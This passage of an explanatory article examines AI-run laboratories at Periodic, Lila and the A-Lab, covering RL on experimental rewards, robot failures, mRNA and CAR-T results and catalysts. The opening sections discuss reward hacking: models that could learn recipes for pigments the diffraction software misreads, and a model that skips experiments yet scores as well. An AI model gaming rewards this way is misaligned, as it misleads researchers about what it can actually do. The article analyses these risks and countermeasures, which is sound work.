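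XRD is easier for a model to exploit, because software has to infer what the peaks mean. If that software regularly mistakes an easily made pigment for a new compound, RL will push the model towards recipes for the pigment. The A-Lab's refinement program was itself trained with RL, on eight patterns from samples of a single compound. Its reward rose as the calculated pattern got closer to the measured one. A close fit doesn't prove that the structure is right, so this reward was already a proxy for what the chemists wanted. The very poor fits in the reanalysis suggest that the program often failed even to match the measured patterns, which is a different problem from reward hacking.

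A developer can make cheating harder by checking high-scoring samples with a different instrument. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. The second instrument has to be prone to different errors from the first, or the same bad samples will pass both tests.

Latent Space mentions two stranger examples from Lila under the heading of reward hacking. In one, a model's reasoning collapsed into repetition. In the other, a model swore at a scientist who kept asking it to redo a plate map, the plan of which sample goes where. Neither is clearly cheating, but if a model controlling a laboratory got stuck in a loop, it could use up chemicals and machine time as well as computing power.

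According to the podcast, Lila's model also sometimes skips the experiment and still gets the right answer. With a reward for correct answers, it would score as well as if it had run a careful test. Skipping the experiment may be fine if the model knows enough chemistry to answer without it, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether the model can investigate something it doesn't know.

### Who repairs the robots?

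The machines also make errors. Szymanski and colleagues report that the A-Lab had an average exception rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half and 2,455 samples. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, caused 89% of the exceptions. The affected task then stopped until a person intervened, though other parts of the laboratory could keep running. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples.

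The rate of problems fell as the researchers learned what tended to go wrong. But a laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day, with one problem in every 26 experiments, would still need about 39 repairs a day.

The A-Lab still needed this kind of help in June 2026. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, Sisson reports, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. The repairs are worth the effort because the laboratory still runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

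For training, the more serious problem is an experimental fault that makes a good choice of compound look like a bad one. In one A-Lab experiment, some of the phosphate evaporated in the furnace, so the final sample contained much less phosphorus than the recipe called for. If the training program records a zero, it teaches the model that the target compound was a poor choice. The evaporated phosphate should count against the recipe rather than the compound, and a jammed robot arm should produce no score. The laboratory can only make those distinctions if it records what went wrong.

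## What have the laboratories produced, and does it show that the bet is working?

By December 2026, Periodic had built a model for reading X-ray diffraction patterns and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lila had developed long-lasting RNA molecules, a cell therapy that worked in monkeys and some promising catalysts. Periodic's model is the best evidence so far for reinforcement learning on laboratory data, but the company seems to have trained it to interpret experiments, not to choose them. Lila's results are closer to useful products, but it is harder to tell how much such training contributed to them.

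### Periodic's first model

Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, in mid-September 2026. According to 机器之心, Neon has about 1 trillion parameters, and Periodic post-trained it on data from its own laboratory to interpret XRD patterns. Periodic says that Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark the company built itself, but so far only Periodic has reported the result. Such a benchmark also shows more about how well Neon handles samples like Periodic's than about how well it would handle a customer's materials and instrument.

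In a talk that spring, *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, Periodic researcher Agarwal (2026) explained how the company was using RL to teach very large models to identify the compounds in a sample. The talk came before Neon, but the task and the size of the models match, so Neon probably came out of the same work.

The model receives a diffraction pattern from the laboratory, searches databases of known crystal structures, and predicts which compounds the sample contains. Rietveld refinement then checks whether those compounds would explain the measured pattern, and the result supplies the reward. Periodic started with this task partly because expert crystallographers still do most of this work by hand, which would hold up a laboratory running thousands of experiments. It also chose the task because it is "(weakly) verifiable," in the words of Agarwal's slides. The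 verification is weak because a wrong structure can also fit a pattern well, as the A-Lab dispute showed.

The training worked, and Agarwal said that performance rose with computing power much as it does in mathematics and coding, even though the data were noisy, real measurements. Before training, the best of several attempts at each pattern scored about 63%. By the end, a typical attempt did about as well as that, and the best attempts had improved too.

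The second improvement, in the model's best attempts, matters more because it means the model can solve patterns it couldn't solve before. Greater reliability mainly saves time, since Periodic could already have used the refinement program to pick the best of several attempts. Early in its training, the model also overtook Kimi K2.6, then one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, although it started from a weaker model.

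General models had plenty of room for improvement on diffraction figures. In a May 2026 test, seven vision-language models tried to name every set of atomic planes that contributed to the tallest peak in each of 250 plotted patterns. They also received the chemical formula and a text description of the crystal structure. The best model, GPT-5.4, was exactly right 37.6% of the time. Periodic described a different task, in which its model has to work out which compounds are present, and GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6 Astra. But the result suggests why a specialist company would start with diffraction.

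The analysis can also be automated without RL. Shin, Bridges and colleagues (2026) argue that RL hides the scientist's judgement. In their alternative, AgentBuild, a scientist writes a marking scheme, a set of exercises graded by difficulty and a body of reference knowledge. A coding agent then edits the analysis agent, and a judge applies the marking scheme to decide whether the changes are good enough. The team tried this on Rietveld refinement. In the A-Lab dispute, a written marking scheme would have let chemists read the rule about disordered compounds beforehand and object to it.

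Better readings make the verifier more accurate, which helps a company that wants to use experiments as rewards. In the earlier example, only about 49% of the candidates that passed the test worked. If better readings halved the false passes, that share would rise to about 65%.

But analyzing a powder more accurately doesn't make it a new material, let alone a superconductor. As of June 2026, Periodic had made early commercial progress but had not demonstrated a scientific breakthrough, according to Maini.

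### From reading results to choosing experiments

Training a model to read diffraction patterns avoids the worst practical problem with laboratory rewards, which is the need to run a new experiment for each score. Once the laboratory has measured a sample, the refinement program can use the resulting pattern to score any number of attempts to interpret it. A developer who needed 16 million scores could get them from 10,000 stored patterns by using each one 1,600 times. A model that is learning to propose recipes still needs a furnace run for every new recipe.

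Agarwal listed RL for scientific discovery under "What's next?" and named slow feedback as a central difficulty. A reward model built from human preferences can score an answer almost at once, while a simulation or an experiment takes much longer. Periodic uses asynchronous training, in which the model keeps making new attempts and learning from old ones while other results are pending, so that a slow experiment doesn't leave all the expensive chips idle. Lila's executives described a similar problem to Latent Space, saying that RL training uses only about 5% of the available computing capacity.

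Asynchronous training has a cost, because by the time a result arrives the model may have changed so much that it would no longer propose that experiment. The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each result's effect on the model by a weight:

w = π_now(y | x) / π_then(y | x)

The top of the ratio is the current model's probability of making the attempt, and the bottom is the older model's. If the older model had a 10% chance of proposing a recipe and the current one has a 2% chance, the result counts a fifth as much as a fresh one. If the probability had instead risen from 1% to 20%, the result would count twenty times as much, so one contaminated sample could push the model a long way in the wrong direction. Agarwal thinks laboratories can't be used at scale unless training can cope with very old results. Periodic's success with diffraction shows that the company can run RL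 on a trillion-parameter model with real measurements, but doesn't show that it can do so when experiments are slow.

### Lila's long-lasting RNA

Lila has done many more biology experiments than anyone could do by hand. Its paper *From prompt to CAR-T*, published on August 28, 2026, describes more than 950,000 messenger RNA (mRNA) sequences that the company designed, made and tested in living cells. An mRNA molecule carries the instructions for making a protein, but enzymes in the cell usually destroy it within minutes or hours. An mRNA drug that lasted longer could work at a lower dose or with fewer injections.

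Lila's model designs three parts of the molecule together. The middle part encodes the protein. The stretch before it affects how readily the cell starts making the protein, and the stretch after it affects how long the molecule survives. In the most striking result, Lila's mRNA for erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, yielded as much protein on day 15 as the benchmark mRNA did on day 2. Lila's sequences for five other proteins also lasted substantially longer in human cells than the sequences they were compared with. The comparisons used the best published sequences because drug companies keep their own formulations secret, and those may be better.

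Lila's dataset grew about 17-fold in twelve months, an average of roughly 2,400 new sequences a day. That is more than a hundred times the number of recipes the A-Lab tested per day, although testing a sequence in a dish of cells is a much smaller job than heating a powder in a furnace.

Lila's account doesn't show how much the model learned. If one sequence in 10,000 were very stable, Lila could find about 95 very stable sequences by testing 950,000 at random. The company says that its model's proposals are strong from the start because it has learned from earlier experiments, and that fewer runs end up as dead ends. That may well be true, but Lila charts the growth of the dataset, not the share of designs that succeeded in each round. The model also looks up relevant sequences in Lila's database before it designs new ones, which could help even a language model with no extra training. Lila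 says it trains the model on the results but doesn't say whether it uses RL.

### From RNA to a therapy in monkeys

In July 2025 von Maltzahn, Lila's chief executive, asked whether the stable mRNA could improve CAR-T therapy. CAR-T gives a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, a new receptor that makes them attack a chosen target. Doctors usually remove the cells, engineer and grow them in a laboratory, and put them back, which is slow and expensive. The newer "in vivo" version injects mRNA for the receptor in tiny fat particles, so the T cells make the receptor inside the body.

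Three Lila Sciences researchers, none with experience in CAR-T, had designs ready within two weeks. Their receptor targets CD20, a protein on the surface of B cells, another type of immune cell. They tested the therapy in cell cultures, then in mice, and then injected it into the veins of monkeys. The work took less than six months, and Lila estimates that it cost a tenth of the usual amount. Lila presented the results at a gene and cell therapy conference in Boston in 2026.

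In Lila's chart, the monkeys' B cells stayed near zero through day 7 and had recovered to 45% of their starting level by day 14. With the competing therapy, they rebounded to 146%. Lila writes that the near-total depletion lasted through day 14, which is longer than its chart shows. It doesn't give the number of monkeys. Primate studies are often small, so a few unusual animals could account for much of the difference between the therapies.

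The result still makes biological sense. If the mRNA lasts longer, the T cells can keep making the receptor for longer, and the B cells should take longer to return. Lila had been using its platform to search for long-lasting mRNA, so the platform's experiments very likely contributed to the therapy. That is good evidence for the first part of the companies' bet, that laboratory data is useful. It is much weaker evidence for the value of RL, since an excellent database of stable sequences could have helped the three scientists similarly.

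Mentat's *Thirteen designs versus a few hundred thousand*, an unsigned critique, objects to how von Maltzahn presented the project at an investor's private summit. Lila had reportedly tested between 200,000 and 300,000 variants for a few million dollars. Lila compared this with Capstan Therapeutics, which reached its lead candidate after about thirteen designs and which AbbVie then bought for up to $2.1 billion. Mentat points out that Capstan's therapy was already in clinical trials and treats autoimmune disease, not cancer. The difference in disease may not matter much, because removing B cells can help with both. Comparing the money is worse, because AbbVie's price reflects what it hoped to earn from the drug, not what Capstan spent designing it.

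Lila has partly answered the critique by publishing the monkey data and the six-month timeline. But the data don't show whether a search on Lila's scale finds something that a small, careful team would miss, which is Mentat's main question. If thirteen designs were enough to produce a drug worth testing in people, the case for 200,000 designs depends on how much better the best of them is.

### Catalysts that an expert called stupid

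Lila's best example of a model making unexpected suggestions comes from its work on electrocatalysts, materials that speed up chemical reactions driven by electricity. Many good electrocatalysts contain platinum or related metals, which are scarce and expensive, so Lila asked its model for alternatives. According to Latent Space, the early suggestions were boring. An expert with 40 papers in the field thought later ones were stupid, but some of those became the best-performing catalysts Lila had made.

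The podcast compares this to "Move 37," which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. The catalyst story is similarly encouraging because the model's suggestion contradicted an expert's view and the experiment supported the suggestion. The suggestions also seem to have improved over successive rounds, as one would expect if the model were learning from its results.

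But "the best they have made" compares Lila's catalysts with its own earlier ones. A manufacturer would want to know how they compare with platinum on activity, lifetime and cost. Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, who leads Lila's work in the physical sciences, says that only materials that scale end up mattering.

### What does "experimentally validated" mean?

The largest figure Lila reports is 10 trillion tokens of experimentally validated reasoning, as many as Periodic estimates are in the text of the internet. Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, says the tokens are records of reasoning, not biological sequences, and that the internet contains almost nothing like them.

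If each experiment accounted for 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, Lila would have needed 100 million experiments. Sacra's *Lila Sciences* describes a system capable of hundreds of experimental iterations a week. At 500 iterations a week, with 1,000 samples each, 100 million experiments would take almost four years. That is possible, but the mRNA program had tested only about 950,000 sequences by August 2026, less than 1% of the number required. So Lila is probably checking many pieces of reasoning against each result and keeping the ones that reached the right answer.

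An experiment can validate an answer without validating the reasoning that led to it. Suppose Lila asks its model which of two mRNA sequences will last longer, and the model works out the answer 40% of the time and guesses the rest. Out of 100 attempts, the model would work out 40 answers and guess another 30 correctly. If Lila kept all 70, about 43% of the reasoning it kept would have ended in a lucky guess. Questions with more options would filter out more of the guesses. If the model had to pick the longest-lasting of 100 sequences, and still worked out the answer 40% of the time, guesses would make up only about 1.5% of the correct attempts.

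A model's written explanation may not be how it reached its answer, because it does much of its reasoning in internal calculations that it never writes down. Latent Space raises this problem with Lila's executives. A correct prediction is still useful for training, and RL can work even when some of the rewarded attempts were lucky. But "10 trillion tokens whose conclusions matched an experiment" would be a clearer and less impressive description. Ten trillion tokens about a few million experiments would also repeat much of the same material and cover far fewer subjects than the same amount of internet text.

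### Does training in one field help in another?

Lila says improvements in reasoning, tool use and experimental design "transfer broadly" across the sciences. This matters more to Lila than to most companies because its projects range from quantum dots and adhesives to gene therapies. Its executives say their general model beats specialist models "sample for sample," meaning that it does better with the same amount of data from the relevant field. A summary of the Latent Space interview has the more cautious claim that it "often" does.

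Even if the stronger claim is true, it does not show that laboratory training transfers from one field to another. A general model has been trained on a great deal of published chemistry and biology, while a specialist model may have been trained only on the measurements in its own dataset. The general model could therefore outperform the specialist because of that published text, even if Lila had never run an experiment in any other field.

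Beam's argument for breadth has the same gap. Sri Kosuri, a biotechnology founder, has asked why a company that has the data would need the model. If Lila has tested nearly a million mRNA sequences, it could sell the best ones. Beam replied that coding models got better because they were also trained on Shakespeare and recipes for carnitas. That is a reasonable defence of training on varied text, which costs little to collect, but Lila has to show that catalyst experiments make its model better at biology and that the improvement is worth the cost of the experiments.

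Lila's most specific example is more persuasive, though more modest. According to Latent Space, what the model learned about small molecules helped it with metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can capture carbon dioxide. These frameworks consist of metal atoms joined by small organic molecules, so the two fields overlap a lot. The mRNA work is similar. Lila's sequences lasted longer for six different proteins, but the stretches on either side of the protein's instructions can often be reused, so one good pair might help with all six.

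Periodic's founders have been more careful, saying they don't know whether learning about superconductors will help with magnets. Neon lets them put off that question. Crystallographers use the same diffraction methods on superconductors, magnets and battery materials, so a model that interprets diffraction patterns well could be useful to many customers even if nothing else it learned transferred between materials. That might be enough for Periodic's business for several years, but it wouldn't mean Neon could do scientific work in general.

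### Can a good test-taker make discoveries?

One doubt about RL comes from inside Lila. Kenneth Stanley, who leads its work on open-endedness, co-wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which argues that the steps towards a great discovery seldom look like the discovery itself. A search that only rewards progress towards the goal can therefore miss them. As Latent Space relays the argument, RL at scale produces a ruthless problem solver, but scientific superintelligence also needs creativity, which nobody has solved yet.

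All the results so far come from problems that people set. Periodic chose to read diffraction patterns, Lila's scientists chose stable mRNA, and von Maltzahn suggested trying it in CAR-T. Agarwal calls generating hypotheses the harder step. The catalyst results show that a model can find a surprising answer to somebody else's question. Such answers are already valuable, and a company could do very well selling them. But rewarding a model for a better catalyst doesn't train it to follow up an odd measurement unrelated to catalysis.

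Lila responds that broad knowledge can replace some of the luck in discovery. Its example is Emily Whitehead, the first child cured by CAR-T therapy. The treatment set off a dangerous immune reaction, and Whitehead survived because a doctor happened to know of an arthritis drug that could calm it. A model with a wide knowledge of medicine might have suggested the drug straight away. But doctors already knew what the drug did, so a model could have made the connection from existing literature, without a laboratory.
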